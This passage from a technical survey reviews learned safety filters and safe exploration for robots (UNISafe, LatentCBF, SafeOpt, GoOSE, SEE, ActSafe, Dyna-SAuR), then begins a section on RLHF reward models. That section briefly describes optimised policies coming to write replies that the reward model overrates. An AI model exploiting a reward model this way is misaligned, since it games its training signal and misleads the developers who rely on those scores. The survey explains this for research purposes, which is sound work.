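The margin l(z) is positive if the state z is itself safe and negative if failure has already happened. The maximum is over the actions available in z. In words, a state is only as safe as the worse of its present margin and the best future the robot can reach from it. For training, researchers usually blend in a little of the present margin,

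V(z) = (1 − γ) l(z) + γ min{ l(z), max V(z′) },

with γ just below 1, so that repeated updates converge on a single answer.

Suppose a robot carrying a tray of glasses is in a state with a margin of 2. Its best action leads to a state with a margin of 1, but every action from there drops the tray, which gives a margin of −1. Working backwards, the middle state has a value of min(1, −1) = −1, and the first state has a value of min(2, −1) = −1, so the robot will drop the tray whatever it does. Now suppose the world model wrongly predicts that one of a hundred possible actions in the middle state leads to a state worth 2. The values of the middle and first states become min(1, 2) = 1 and min(2, 1) = 1. Both states now look safe, even if the other 99 predictions are correct, because the equation takes the maximum over actions.

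### Escapes that exist only in the model

*Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) gives an example of this kind of error. A simulated car had to avoid two areas, and the training data had no examples of it entering one of them. In the world model's predictions, a car that entered that area jumped out of it to a safe spot. A critic trained on such predictions learns to treat the path into the area as harmless.

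Their remedy, UNISafe, treats high uncertainty as a failure. It trains an ensemble, which is a set of networks that learn the same prediction task from the same data but start from different random weights. Their predictions tend to agree where data are plentiful and differ where data are scarce. UNISafe measures this disagreement, excluding the randomness that each network predicts in the outcome, and the critic learns to avoid any action for which the disagreement exceeds a threshold. The researchers set the threshold so that familiar actions in held-out recordings rarely exceed it. This limits false alarms but not missed dangers, because limiting misses would require examples of unfamiliar cases.

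In one test, the training data held 1,000 safe drives and no failures. The critic still recognised 95% of unsafe states and 93% of safe ones. An alternative that checked only whether the predicted state looked familiar recognised 56% of the unsafe states, because a predicted jump to safety ends in a familiar state. The results depended heavily on the threshold, and raising it by 0.3 reduced the share of unsafe states recognised to 43%. The test also suited the method because the area missing from the data was exactly the forbidden area, so avoiding unfamiliar states meant avoiding unsafe ones.

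In a harder task, a simulated arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three without toppling the top one. The training data included failures, except for one filter that was trained only on successes. Each row of the table covers 1,000 random starting positions.

| Filter | Safe success (%) | Failure (%) | Ran out of time (%) | Actions replaced (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58 | 41 | 1 | 0 |
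| Known failures only | 68 | 30 | 1 | 7.2 |
| Uncertainty only, trained on successes | 71 | 28 | 1 | 13.5 |
| Known failures and uncertainty (UNISafe) | 72 | 20 | 8 | 37.7 |
| COMBO, a method with pessimistic value estimates | 47 | 41 | 12 | 54.8 |

Adding uncertainty to a filter that already used recorded failures cut the failure rate from 30% to 20%, but the filter replaced five times as many actions. Using uncertainty without recorded failures worked less well, which suggests that caution only partly makes up for missing data. Replacing an action helps only if the new action is safer. COMBO replaced more than half of all actions, and the arm still failed as often as it did with no filter.

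### A critic that rarely sees the task

The critic can lack data even when the world model is accurate. It usually learns by reinforcement learning inside the world model, from a replay buffer of actions the safety policy chose and their results. A safety policy that must avoid spilling a bag of sweets may never pick up the bag. In use, however, the critic must judge a task policy's proposals to lift it. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) identifies this mismatch as one of two faults in existing filters.

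The mismatch is especially harmful if the filter adjusts actions gradually instead of switching to the safety policy. Their filter, LatentCBF, looks for the action a closest to the proposal that satisfies

Q(z, a) − ε ≥ α [ Q(z, a_safe) − ε ].

Here Q(z, a) is the critic's value for taking action a in state z, a_safe is the safety policy's action, and ε is a small allowance for error. If α is 0.85, the robot may give up at most 15% of its available safety in one step. Applying the rule requires the critic to compare many actions that the safety policy would never choose.

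Nakamura and colleagues fill half the replay buffer with trajectories from a task policy. They also correct the other fault, which comes from the labels rather than from missing data. People label each image only as "spilled" or "not spilled", so the learned margin jumps at the boundary and most actions look equally safe until it is too late to prevent a spill. A penalty on steep changes makes the margin smoother.

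They tested the filters on a real arm picking up an open bag of sweets, with 20 trials from each of three starting positions.

| Filter | Spilled (%) | Stalled (%) | Lifted safely (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62 | 0 | 38 |
| Switching to the safety policy | 0 | 62 | 38 |
| Gradual, without the smoother margin | 0 | 62 | 38 |
| Gradual, with the smoother margin (LatentCBF) | 0 | 20 | 80 |

The switching filter used the same critic as LatentCBF, so the mixed data doesn't explain the doubling in success. A separate experiment tested the mixing by having the arm follow a scripted diagonal lift that always spilled the sweets if nothing intervened. Without task-policy data, the gradual filter made erratic movements and spilled in 20% of trials, more often than with the data. The researchers plot only ten lifts for each method, so the difference may be just a couple of spills.

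This gap in the data is easy to fill because the world model generates the extra trajectories, so no real sweets have to be spilled. But trajectories generated by the world model can't correct its errors. If the model wrongly predicts that sweets stay in a tilted bag, the critic will now learn that error from more examples. The developer also needs the task policy before training the filter, and a different task policy may propose actions that are still missing from the critic's training data.

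### An ensemble that agrees on the wrong answer

Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, tested safety filters in an environment that changed after training. They trained a world model on 1,500 drives by a simulated car, then added a slippery zone where the car went 1.5 times as fast. With existing filters, the car hit an obstacle. UNISafe's ensemble disagreement stayed below the threshold until the collision and was no higher inside the zone than outside. All the networks in the ensemble had learned from drives at the normal speed, so they made the same wrong prediction.

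Another filter, ACoFi, also missed the change. Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai designed it because they expect a learned critic to err more in poorly represented regions, which makes a fixed threshold unreliable (*Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, 2026). ACoFi compares the critic's estimate with an updated estimate one step later and becomes more cautious if the first was too optimistic. But both estimates come from the same critic, which rated the car as getting safer for several steps in the slippery zone, so ACoFi found no error to correct. Its guarantee also depends on the critic, because it limits how often the critic's value falls below a predicted bound, not how often the robot fails.

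Cao and Bansal instead measure the world model's error directly. After each step, they compare the predicted latent state ẑ with the state z that the encoder infers from the new images. The error is the distance between the two, e = ‖z − ẑ‖. From the errors so far, the filter sets a radius q and scores the next proposal by the lowest value within that distance of the prediction:

V̄(ẑ) = min V(z), over all z with ‖z − ẑ‖ ≤ q.

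A larger error widens the search, which usually lowers the score and makes the filter step in earlier. The filter starts with the largest allowed search radius and adjusts it as errors come in, aiming for 20% of errors to exceed it. Each error above the radius lowers an internal setting by 0.04, which makes later radii larger, and each error within the radius raises the setting by 0.01. In the slippery zone, the error rose sharply, and the filter steered the car away in time.

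In a second simulation, an arm had to put a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. Under ordinary conditions, Cao and Bansal's filter had the fewest failures and a success rate similar to the others'. With delayed images or a changed time step, it had the highest success rate and far fewer failures than ACoFi or a filter with no adjustment. UNISafe failed even less often, but it frequently left the task unfinished because its disagreement signal, which was too weak in the car simulation, was too strong in this one. It kept classifying the arm's state as unfamiliar and calling the safety policy until the arm stalled.

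Four filters were tested on a real robot arm that threw a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. Under each of three conditions, the arm replayed 20 recorded failures and 20 recorded successes with each filter, for 480 runs in total. All four filters prevented many failures under ordinary conditions. When the arm jerked the tomato out of the pan, only UNISafe and the new filter still prevented most failures. With delayed images, the new filter prevented twice as many failures as the best of the older filters. Because each filter was tested on 20 recorded failures per condition, small differences between filters mean little.

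Their guarantee is weak at these settings. With a probability of at least 75%, the error exceeds the radius on at most 45% plus 17/T of the steps in a run of T steps, or 62% for a run of 100 steps. The guarantee also assumes that new runs resemble the calibration runs, and it doesn't rule out large errors at the dangerous moments.

These experiments test a change in the world rather than a lack of failure data, since failures made up 43% of the training runs for the simulated arm and 30% for the real one. If the training data had lacked failures, the method would have helped only if the world model's errors became visible while the robot could still recover. In a slippery zone the errors appear early, because the car moves farther than predicted at every step. If a gripper slowly loosens its hold on a cup, the predictions may be accurate until the cup falls. The pessimistic search also relies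 on the critic to identify bad states, so it can't find a danger the critic hasn't learned.

Ensemble disagreement can also miss an obstacle that is missing from the world model's predictions. *The Posterior–Prior Epistemic Gap* found that, in a driving simulator, the model's representation of the current image contained the obstacle but its predictions of later states did not. Disagreement scored 0.52 at flagging obstacles, where 0.5 is chance. The car avoided none of the obstacles when it wasn't given their coordinates. The signals of world-model error that Hansen and Wang tested may share this weakness.

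### Error rates of a hazard critic

Most of these studies count failures, which depend on the critic, the safety policy and the task together. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (Keswani, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) also measured the critic's mistakes. Its agent learns from a fixed set of recordings. At each step, the agent generates 16 possible actions, discards those its hazard critic rates as unsafe, and takes the remaining action with the highest expected reward.

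Violations occurred in three of the five simulated tasks checked. In those three, the critic rated 12.5%, 22.1% and 25.7% of unsafe actions as safe. Across all five tasks, it rated between 9.2% and 32.4% of safe actions as unsafe.

These rates may overstate the critic's errors. A step counted as unsafe if any violation occurred later in the episode, even if a better policy could have recovered. The agent is also more likely to take actions that the critic rates as safe, so its actions include more of the critic's optimistic mistakes than a random sample would. The rates therefore don't show how much of the error comes from missing data.

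In a more direct test of that question, they trained the agent for three tasks on only the 20% of recordings with the lowest total cost. It still broke no rules, but its return fell from 0.81 to 0.46 on one task and from 0.83 to 0.27 on another, and barely changed on the third. This looks like excess caution rather than optimism, but the critic may not be the cause. Each task penalised excessive speed, so the low-cost recordings were probably slower, and an agent that stays close to slow recordings will get a lower return whatever its critic has learned.

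The recordings they kept also contained some violations. When Xue and colleagues removed every violation from similar data, the FISOR agent, which also uses a hazard critic, became unsafe on every task. The methods differ, but together the results suggest that a few real failures in the data are much better than none.

Jang, Park and colleagues (2025), in *EigenSafe*, take a different approach and train the critic to track the probability of staying safe. Over a long period, the chance of having had no failure after t steps, starting from state x, is roughly

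c · φ(x) · γᵗ.

The number γ describes the whole policy, φ(x) measures how safe one state is relative to others, and c is a constant. If γ is 0.99, the chance of staying safe halves about every 69 steps. A version of φ that also depends on the action can rank proposed actions.

For a real robot arm that poured almonds into a pan, Jang and colleagues trained this critic on 150 successes and 203 failures. At each step, the arm generated 50 possible actions and used the one with the tenth-highest safety score. Higher-scoring actions were generally safer, but always taking the top one was less safe than this trend would predict. Jang and colleagues attribute this to top-scoring actions being unlike those in the training data. We would also expect this result because choosing the highest score favours actions whose safety the critic overestimates.

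The method relies on labelled failures, and more accurate mathematics for long-term risk doesn't remove that need. Without enough labelled failures, especially when learning from fixed recordings, the method may fail to distinguish safe regions from those where data are scarce. If the critic and the policy learn together, it may also overestimate safety before the policy has settled.

### What caution costs

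Treating uncertainty as danger works best when unfamiliar states really are dangerous, the filter can detect the model's uncertainty, and the robot has a safe fallback. When unfamiliar states are harmless, the filter blocks useful actions. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) measures how often this happens in a simulated maze, where a planner pushes a ball to a goal past a block that is visible only in the camera image. The study uses held-out hazards to set each filter's threshold so that the filter accepts a chosen share of hazards, then counts how many safe actions the filter refuses.

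| Target share of hazards accepted | Safe actions refused, world model's latent state | Safe actions refused, separate safety encoder |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4.1% | 4.4% |
| 5% | 19.5% | 11.4% |
| 2% | 30.2% | 16.1% |
| 1% | 40.2% | 20.5% |
| 0.2% | 66.8% | 28.0% |

At the 2% setting, the filter that used the world model's latent state stopped the planner before it reached its goal in 61% of the episodes where the goal was reachable. The planner reached the goal in the other 39%, compared with 72% with no filter.

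The filter failed because the world model's encoder had dropped the block from the latent state. Mootz and colleagues checked this with 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, so that the same action was a hazard in one scene and safe in the other. The filter gave the same answer within every pair, refusing the action in both scenes in 484 pairs and accepting it in both in 116. It met its 2% target for hazards overall but accepted 15.3% of those caused by the block. More failure data would probably not have helped much, since 16.8% of the recorded actions were already hazards.

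A separate encoder trained only on safety labels distinguished 86% of the pairs. With this encoder, the planner reached 72% of its goals, and collisions with the block fell from 11% of episodes to 1%. But 6% of episodes ended with the ball touching a wall, compared with 1% or less for the two more cautious filters. Adding the safety labels to the world model's training helped little. The resulting filter distinguished 10% of the pairs and stopped the planner in 68% of episodes.

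Setting a threshold this way also requires recorded hazards. To accept at most a share δ of hazards, the method needs at least 1/δ − 1 recorded ones, which is 49 for a 2% limit and 9,999 for 0.01%. Mootz and colleagues had 598 from random actions in a simulator. An operator whose robot has never failed has none and can calibrate only the rate of false alarms, as Seo and colleagues did.

A filter can also remain too cautious, as with Bharadhwaj and colleagues' critic, unless the robot tries the blocked actions in small steps from states known to be safe.

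## Exploring up to the edge of the known safe region

A robot can learn, without failing, which unfamiliar actions are safe if it starts from actions it knows are safe and works outward in steps too small to take it from safe to unsafe. This is a form of *boundary sampling*, which means deliberately gathering data near the line between safe and unsafe, except that every sample stays on the safe side.

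### Small steps from a safe start

Sui and colleagues introduced SafeOpt, the best-known method of this kind, in 2015. *Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2019) describes the problem that SafeOpt and its successors address. A user wants to tune a setting x, such as a robot's walking speed, and each trial returns a noisy measurement of a safety margin q(x) that must never fall below zero. The user must know at least one safe setting at the start, because otherwise the first trial could fail.

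1. A confidence band. A Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the margin at untried settings from measurements at nearby ones, gives each setting a lower bound l(x) and an upper bound u(x). The true margin lies between them with high probability.
2. A limit L on how much the margin can change per unit of distance, called a Lipschitz constant. A new setting x is safe to try if some setting z, already known to be safe, satisfies l(z) − L·|x − z| ≥ 0.
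3. A preference for informative trials. A safe setting z could enlarge the safe set if u(z) − L·|x − z| ≥ 0 for some x outside it. SafeOpt tries the most uncertain setting among these and the ones that might turn out to be best.

Suppose the margin is 1.0 at x = 0, it changes by at most 2 per unit, and measurements are exact. The margin can't reach zero before 0.5, so every setting up to 0.5 is safe to try. A trial at 0.2 would be a poor choice, because the margin there is at most 1.4, so the trial could extend the safe range only to 0.9. A trial at 0.5 could extend it to 1.5. If the margin at 0.5 turns out to be 0.6, the robot can safely try 0.5 + 0.6/2 = 0.8. If the margin there is 0.2, it can go on to 0.8 + 0.2/2 = 0.9.

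If the margin keeps falling as fast as it did between 0.5 and 0.8, it reaches zero at 0.95. Each new trial covers two-thirds of the remaining distance, so the trials approach the edge without crossing it. Measurement noise makes the steps shorter. If each measurement could be off by 0.1, the margin at 0.5 could be as low as 0.5, and the next trial could go only as far as 0.75.

Every margin in the resulting log is positive. The log locates the edge well but contains no data from a setting of 1.0. The log would be the same whether the robot would stumble there and recover or fall. It would also be the same if a second safe range began at 1.2, beyond a gap that small safe steps can't cross. These differences don't affect the choice of the next trial, but they matter if a shove carries the robot over the edge, or if developers train a world model on the log and use it to predict what happens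 at 1.0. A policy that seeks out violations would supply the missing data, but only where violations are acceptable.

### A margin that shrinks before anything breaks

SafeOpt avoids failures because the margin gives advance warning. Heim, von Rohr and colleagues (2019) point out in *A Learnable Safety Measure* that people usually pick this margin by hand, and that it only indicates what might cause a failure. Their examples include engine temperature and the steepness of the ground under a rover. If the only signal is whether the robot fell, every safe trial returns the same value, so there is no warning as the trials approach the edge.

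They propose a margin derived from the failures. For each state, it counts the actions after which failure can still be avoided. If the actions are continuous, it measures the size of that set. In their toy example, a spaceship hovers above the ground and can fire its thrusters at two levels or fall. In one state, only one action avoids a crash, so the measure is 1. In another, the ship hasn't crashed yet but no action can save it, so the measure is 0.

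Learning this measure without a model of the dynamics requires failures, because every other update relies on the current estimate of the measure. Heim and colleagues' convergence argument assumes unlimited random sampling, including fatal actions. It also assumes a first estimate that overrates safety, which they note encourages visits to failure states. In practice, they choose actions using a more cautious estimate, which greatly reduces the number of failures during learning but removes the guarantee that the estimate becomes correct.

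Engineers who can identify a measurable warning sign may not need to observe any failures. Otherwise, they will probably need to observe some. The sign must also be relevant to the type of failure. For example, measuring the steepness of the ground doesn't help a rover detect loose sand.

### Exploring only towards the goal

Suppose the robot in the example works best at a setting of 0.3. SafeOpt may still run trials at 0.8 and 0.9, because it is designed to map the safe set for its own sake. The number of wasted trials grows quickly with the number of settings to tune. Two settings with 200 possible values each give 40,000 combinations, and the edge of the safe set becomes a long curve instead of a point or two.

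Turchetta and colleagues' alternative, GoOSE, lets an ordinary optimiser that ignores safety suggest a setting. If the setting is already in the safe set, the robot tries it. If not, GoOSE tries safe settings whose margins could show that the suggestion is safe too. It continues until the suggestion joins the safe set, or until the margins are known to a chosen accuracy ε and still don't show that the suggestion is safe. In the second case, GoOSE rules out the suggestion and the optimiser makes another. The worst-case number of safety measurements is the same as for mapping everything, and it at least quadruples when ε is halved, but GoOSE only takes that many if they are needed to check the optimiser's suggestions.

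In a simulation based on maps of 16 locations on Mars, a rover had to find a safe path across the terrain. The actual rover can climb slopes of up to 30 degrees, but the researchers set the limit at 25. GoOSE needed 30% as many samples to find its first safe path as an earlier method that explored without a goal. A third method, which doesn't guarantee finding a path, needed 38%, but its total travel cost while exploring was much lower.

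In another test, the optimiser searched for the highest value of randomly generated functions, and GoOSE reached good values faster than SafeOpt. However, the researchers used the same function as both the objective and the safety margin. The best setting therefore always had the largest margin, and sampling the edge of the safe region is most wasteful in that case. We expect GoOSE to have a smaller advantage for a racing car, because the car's fastest line runs close to the limit of its grip.

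In theory, GoOSE never tries an unsafe setting, with high probability. The experiments departed from the theory in two ways, both common in this field. Because the Lipschitz constant of an unknown function is hard to estimate, the researchers relied on the confidence band alone, and they set it at three standard deviations instead of the wider value that the proof requires. They also tuned the Gaussian process for each Martian site with 1,000 noisy measurements at random places on the map, which in reality could come from satellite images. A satellite can safely measure slopes that would tip the rover over, but few other robots have such an easy way to get information about places they must not go.

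A log from GoOSE covers even less of the edge than one from SafeOpt, because GoOSE explores only what the current goal requires. If the goal changes, GoOSE has to resume exploring.

### The failures a constraint has to exclude

In *On exploration requirements for learning safety constraints*, Massiani, Heim and Trimpe (2021) determine how much of the edge a safety filter must know when the policy it filters is fixed. The filter has a *constraint*, a set of allowed actions for each state, and carries out the allowed action closest to the one the policy proposes. An action is fatal here if it makes failure unavoidable, even if the failure comes later.

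In states where failure is still avoidable, the *critical set* consists of the fatal actions that are at least as close to the policy's proposal as the nearest safe action is. Suppose the policy proposes a thrust of 0.7, and any thrust above 0.5 is fatal. The nearest safe action is 0.5, which is 0.2 away, so the critical set runs from just above 0.5 up to 0.9. A constraint that wrongly allows 0.95 or forbids 0.1 does no harm, because the filter will still choose 0.5, which is closer to 0.7. But if the constraint wrongly allows 0.6, the filter will choose that over 0.5 and cause a crash.

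Massiani and colleagues prove that this holds in general. Their result covers any constraint that allows the nearest safe actions and is a closed set, so that a closest action exists. With such a constraint, the filter behaves exactly as it would with a perfect one if and only if the constraint excludes the whole critical set.

The theorem greatly reduces the amount of failure data needed. If the policy's proposed action is safe, the critical set in that state is empty, so a policy that never proposes a fatal action needs no information about failures. For other policies, the relevant failures are the ones the policy tends to cause. A learner will also encounter these failures without searching for them, because a constraint that wrongly allows a critical action lets the filter pick it, and the learner then uses the resulting failure to correct the constraint.

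Massiani and colleagues tested this on a simulated hovering spaceship whose state and thrust were each a single number. Over 20 episodes, the learner collected 196 samples and failed four times, the last time in episode 15. Its final constraint excluded 43% of the truly safe combinations of state and action, but the filtered actions differed from the ideal ones by an average of 2% of the thrust range, and by at most 10%. When the policy proposed thrusts at random, every fatal action was critical, so the constraint had to be right almost everywhere. After 197 samples, it excluded 9% of the safe combinations.

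Four crashes are acceptable in a toy simulation but wouldn't be on a real aircraft, and the theorem doesn't require them. In the thrust example, a search that works its way up to 0.5 and forbids everything it hasn't certified also excludes the whole critical set, without any failures. Sampling along the part of the boundary next to the policy's proposals would therefore be enough, provided that a measurable margin exists.

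This reassurance holds only while the policy stays fixed because, as Massiani and colleagues note, the critical set changes with the policy. If further training raises the proposed thrust from 0.7 to 0.8, the nearest safe action is now 0.3 away and the wrongly allowed thrust of 0.95 is only 0.15 away, so the filter picks 0.95. An error that was harmless under the old policy now causes a crash, although neither the data nor the constraint has changed. A policy still in training, or an optimiser that searches widely, may reach many such errors.

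### When the robot's next state is uncertain

In SafeOpt's setting, each trial is separate from the next. When a robot moves, however, each action determines the state it must act from next, and a state can be harmless in itself but impossible to return from. Yang, Zheng and Li (2026), in *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration*, study how far a robot can safely explore in this case.

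Their method, SEE, starts with an *uncertain model*, which lists the possible next states for each state and action. Each list must include the true next state. A *feasible zone* is a set of state-action pairs in which every state obeys the safety rule and every listed next state has at least one action in the zone, so the robot can never be forced to leave. SEE repeatedly computes the largest feasible zone under the current model, then explores that zone fully and uses the results to shorten the lists. Yang and colleagues call the point where neither the zone nor the lists change any more the equilibrium of safe exploration.

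They prove that the zone can't grow unless some list outside it gets shorter. All the data come from inside the zone, so shortening a list outside it requires inferring something about the outside from inside data. To make that possible, they assume a Lipschitz constant for the dynamics. Suppose the robot's action at some point leads to position 3, and the constant is 1.5. A state-action pair one unit away must then lead to somewhere between 1.5 and 4.5. If that pair's list includes position 6, SEE can cross it off without trying the pair.

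The first test was a simple simulated vehicle whose position, speed and acceleration take whole-number values. SEE found the entire true safe zone in eight rounds without breaking the safety rule. The final model listed no surplus next states inside that zone, but an average of 5.6 per state-action pair outside it. Even fully successful safe exploration therefore leaves the model uncertain about the region beyond the edge. But its lists still contain the true next state, whereas the robot world models that turned failed grasps into successes gave a single wrong answer.

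The result was very sensitive to the assumed Lipschitz constant, whose true value was 1.73.

| Assumed constant | Rounds until the process stopped | Share of the true safe zone found (%) | Surplus next states outside the zone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.73 | 8 | 100 | 5.6 |
| 1.90 | 10 | 100 | 8.4 |
| 2.00 | 2 | 1.08 | 12.0 |
| 2.50 | 1 | 0.84 | 12.0 |

An overestimate of 10% did little harm, but one of 16% stopped the exploration almost at once. SEE also depended on good initial knowledge, and it found 0.04% of the zone when it started without a small region where the model was exact. On a pendulum, SEE stopped at 52% of the safe zone with its default settings, while on a steered vehicle avoiding an obstacle it reached 96% without an exact starting region.

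Yang and colleagues suggest starting with a high constant and lowering it until the zone is large enough to be useful, without going below the true value. This is risky because the zone keeps growing even after the constant has fallen too low. They also describe estimating the constant from recorded data by finding the steepest change between pairs of samples. But if the data come only from safe behaviour, the estimate has the same selection effect as any other model trained on them. For example, a walking robot's motion changes smoothly with its commands until a foot slips, and then changes abruptly, so data from safe walking would not include the steepest change.

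SEE works through every state and action on a grid, and its running time grows with the cube of their number. It also assumes that the same action in the same state always has the same result. Yang and colleagues outline how neural networks might replace the grid, but tested only systems with two or three state variables.

### A limit on average cost

*ACTSAFE* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2025) starts from a set of whole policies instead of a zone of states and actions. The agent learns a dynamics model that estimates its uncertainty. In the first phase, the agent considers only policies whose predicted cost stays within a limit under every model that fits the data so far. From these, it picks the policy that will visit the situations where the model's uncertainty is highest. As the uncertainty falls, more policies qualify. After a fixed number of episodes, the agent stops exploring for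 its own sake and pursues reward under the same cost limit.

The guarantee assumes smooth dynamics, random noise of a known form, a known cost function and at least one safe policy to start from. Under these conditions, with high probability, the *expected total cost* of every episode stays within the limit. This is weaker than a guarantee of never failing. If each collision adds 1 to the total cost and the limit is 2, a policy that collides twenty times in one episode out of ten, and never in the others, meets the limit exactly.

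A version of ActSafe with a Gaussian process incurred no safety penalties during ten episodes of exploration on two simple simulated tasks, swinging up a pendulum and swinging up a pole on a cart. A version that trusted the model's average prediction and ignored its uncertainty did incur penalties, as did an exploration method with no safety mechanism. However, ActSafe's caution meant that it earned somewhat less reward than either of them afterwards.

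Gaussian processes become impractical with camera images, so As and colleagues used an ensemble of neural networks instead for tasks in which a simulated robot had to navigate by sight. ActSafe broke the safety limit much less than the methods it was compared with, and it earned slightly less reward than the best of them. The guarantee doesn't carry over to this version, because it requires uncertainty estimates that contain the truth, and an ensemble's may not.

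Keeping a neural network with random initial weights safe is impractical without prior knowledge, according to As and colleagues, so they gave every method a warm-up of 200,000 steps in which nothing penalised unsafe behaviour. The warm-up was under 5% of all the data, and they compare it to early testing under supervision. But a robot that moves freely among obstacles for 200,000 steps will probably hit some of them. ActSafe's low rate of violations afterwards may be partly due to those collisions, and no experiment in the main comparison tests this by removing them from the warm-up data.

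### A filter trained on imagined failures

*Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*, by Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026), combines safe exploration with a learned filter. In Dyna, an architecture that Sutton described in 1991, an agent learns partly from experience simulated by its own model. The paper's algorithm, Dyna-SAuR, repeats the following cycle.

1. It trains an ensemble of seven networks to predict the next state, and marks out a "certain region" in which their predictions agree closely enough.
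2. It trains a safety filter entirely inside this model. The filter earns 1 point for each simulated step and pays a large penalty if the simulated robot either fails or leaves the certain region.
3. It trains a task policy behind the filter, partly in the model and partly in the real environment, where the policy collects 40,000 new steps.
4. The new data enlarge the certain region, so the next filter can be less restrictive.

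Random starting points would give the filter too little practice at recovering from trouble. So in the harder of the two tasks, 45% of the simulated runs used to train the filter start from states shortly before an earlier simulated failure. Another 45% start from runs that earned high reward, where needless caution would do the most harm. When Eisele and colleagues removed both kinds of starting point, failures rose. This suggests that failures can be too rare in imagined data as well as in real data, though the test doesn't show how much each kind of starting point contributed.

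In the easier task, a cart had to carry a balanced pole to a goal near the end of its track. Dyna-SAuR failed at most once in each of ten training runs and earned more reward than the two established safe-learning methods. In the harder task, a two-legged walker had to move forward without falling or jumping too high, and Dyna-SAuR earned about as much reward as the better of those two methods. In both tasks, it had at least a hundred times fewer failures than any other method. A similar algorithm without a safety mechanism earned the most reward.

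The failure counts begin after an initial stage of data collection, which had no safety constraints. The data came from a controller designed to keep the robot upright, with noise added to its actions and every second action replaced by a random one. This stage took 30,000 steps for the cart and 4,000,000 for the walker. No episode lasts longer than 500 steps, so the walker's data come from at least 8,000 episodes. Eisele and colleagues gave the competing methods the same number of steps before counting, so the comparison is fair. But the total number of failures needed to produce a safe walker is surely higher than reported, and possibly much higher. Eisele and colleagues suggest that recordings from any other source could replace this stage. Logs from a carefully operated robot might not work as well, because the filter needs data on what many different actions do in each state, and a careful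 operator tries few of them.

### Whether imagined failures are circular

Training a filter on failures imagined by a model that has seen few real ones can be circular, depending on which parts of the failure the model has to supply. In Dyna-SAuR, the model supplies only the motion leading up to the failure. People supply the rule for what counts as one, which is that the cart passes 4.8 on its track in either direction or the pole tilts by more than 0.42 radians. Each simulated run ends there, so the model never has to predict what happens next.

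A pole tilting at 0.41 radians obeys the same physics as one at 0.43, so a model that has learned how poles tip can predict a pole crossing the failure threshold even if its data contains no failures. These imagined failures add no new information about the world, because they follow from the existing data and the failure rule. Together, the data and the rule imply, for example, that a pole at 0.3 radians and tipping fast can no longer be saved.

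Training a safety filter on failures predicted by a learned model becomes circular when the predictions depend on something that happens only near failure. For example, a warehouse robot's log might end at ten degrees of lean. If the engineers define failure as leaning more than ten degrees, the model can predict useful failures, because its training data includes how the robot moves at eight and nine degrees. If they define failure as hitting the floor, the model has to extrapolate everything between ten degrees and the floor. The filter will then learn from those extrapolations, and more simulated runs will only repeat them. Engineers can avoid this by choosing the ten-degree definition, but the filter might then never allow the robot up a ramp.

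Penalising the filter for leaving the certain region is meant to prevent such errors, and Eisele and colleagues checked whether it does. For the cart, they compared predictions from the first five cycles' models with the true next state, using two grids of 6,561 states each and 32 random actions in every state. Every prediction inside the certain region had an error below 0.01, and the models were also accurate well beyond that region. The filter therefore learned from predictions that were accurate at least one step ahead.

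This is good evidence for the cart, whose motion is smooth. The researchers report no similar check for the walker, whose motion changes abruptly when its feet strike the ground. Disagreement among networks would also miss an error they all share, as it did in Cao and Bansal's slippery zone. PROCO's trouble with longer imagined paths is also consistent with this.

### What takes the place of failure data

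Each method avoids failures, or most of them, by requiring some other knowledge in advance.

| Method | Knowledge needed in advance | Failures while learning |
|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt and GoOSE | A safe starting point, a measurable margin, and a limit on how fast it changes | None, with high probability, if the assumptions hold |
| Massiani and colleagues' learner | A policy to filter and a cautious first constraint | Four in 20 episodes |
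| SEE | A list of possible outcomes that includes the true one, a safe starting zone, and a limit on how fast the dynamics change | None in three simulated tasks |
| ActSafe | A cost function and safe starting policies, or a 200,000-step warm-up for the version that uses images | No cost in the two simplest tasks; a limit on average cost elsewhere |
| Dyna-SAuR | A failure rule and 30,000 to 4,000,000 steps of varied data | At most one per run for the cart, after the initial data |

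Some of this knowledge is easy to get, since engineers usually know a robot's mass to within a few per cent and can say how far a cart may roll. A limit on how quickly safety can change is harder to get, because safe data can show that a proposed limit is too low but can't show that it is high enough. Two safe trials refute the limit if their margins differ by more than it allows, but the margin could still drop ten times faster just past the last safe trial, and no number of safe trials would rule this out.

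The engineers could measure the grip of the warehouse robot's foot on dry concrete, wet concrete and the ramp by switching the robot off and pulling the foot with a spring scale until it slips. Each slip is also a failure, but it involves only one foot under controlled conditions, and the test costs almost nothing. They would learn more about the ramp this way than from another thousand hours of careful walking on a dry floor.

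## Reward models that lose accuracy as the policy is optimised

The reward models used to train chatbots learn from people's judgements of replies from an early version of the policy. Reinforcement learning then changes the policy, so the reward model has to score replies unlike the ones people judged.

### From comparisons to a score

The usual procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), has three steps.

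1. Developers train a language model to imitate example answers. This gives the early policy.
2. The early policy writes two replies to each of many prompts, and people pick the better one. The reward model learns from their choices.
3. Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy to raise the scores that the reward model gives its replies.

In the second step, most developers assume that the chance of a person preferring reply a to reply b depends only on the difference between their scores:

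P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + e^−(R(a) − R(b))).

If reply a scores 2 and reply b scores 1, the reward model predicts that people will choose a about 73% of the time. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. When developers then optimise the policy against these scores, they usually subtract a penalty proportional to the KL divergence between the current policy and the starting one, so that the policy keeps writing replies like those the reward model was trained on.

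The comparisons used to train a reward model include many bad replies. In one experiment in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025), the early policy's summaries beat the reference summaries only 17.8% of the time. But the comparisons lack the replies that become common under optimisation because they score well, including poor ones that the reward model overrates. These are missing because the early policy almost never wrote them, not because anyone was careful to avoid them.

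### How true quality rises and then falls

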